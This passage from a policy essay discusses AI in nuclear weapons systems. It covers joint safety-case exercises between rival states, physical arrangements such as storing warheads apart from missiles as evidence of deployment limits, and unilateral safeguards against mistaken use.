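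Experts from rival states could also practise by writing a joint safety case for the maintenance summariser on an imaginary radar. A Chinese and an American team, for example, could try to defeat each other's claims and agree on what evidence would be convincing. This would not verify the real systems, but each side would learn whether the other understood the problem. NTI has already held workshops on fail-safe reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, so there are people who could take part in such an exercise.

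Physical arrangements provide the best evidence that a deployment is limited. If a state stores its warheads apart from its missiles, observers can see that crews would need hours to assemble them, a delay that no software change could remove. A launch switch that only a person can turn is somewhat less convincing, since engineers could bypass it without observers noticing. States that rely on launching within minutes are unlikely to accept separate storage because they would lose that ability.

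Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that AI in nuclear systems could be a more promising subject for cooperation than other nuclear or AI issues, although this year's conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. But much of the benefit does not depend on agreement. States can strengthen safeguards against mistaken use without negotiation, a treaty or verification, as the European Leadership Network (2026) points out. A government that finds and removes a dangerous permission makes its rivals safer even if they don't know about it.
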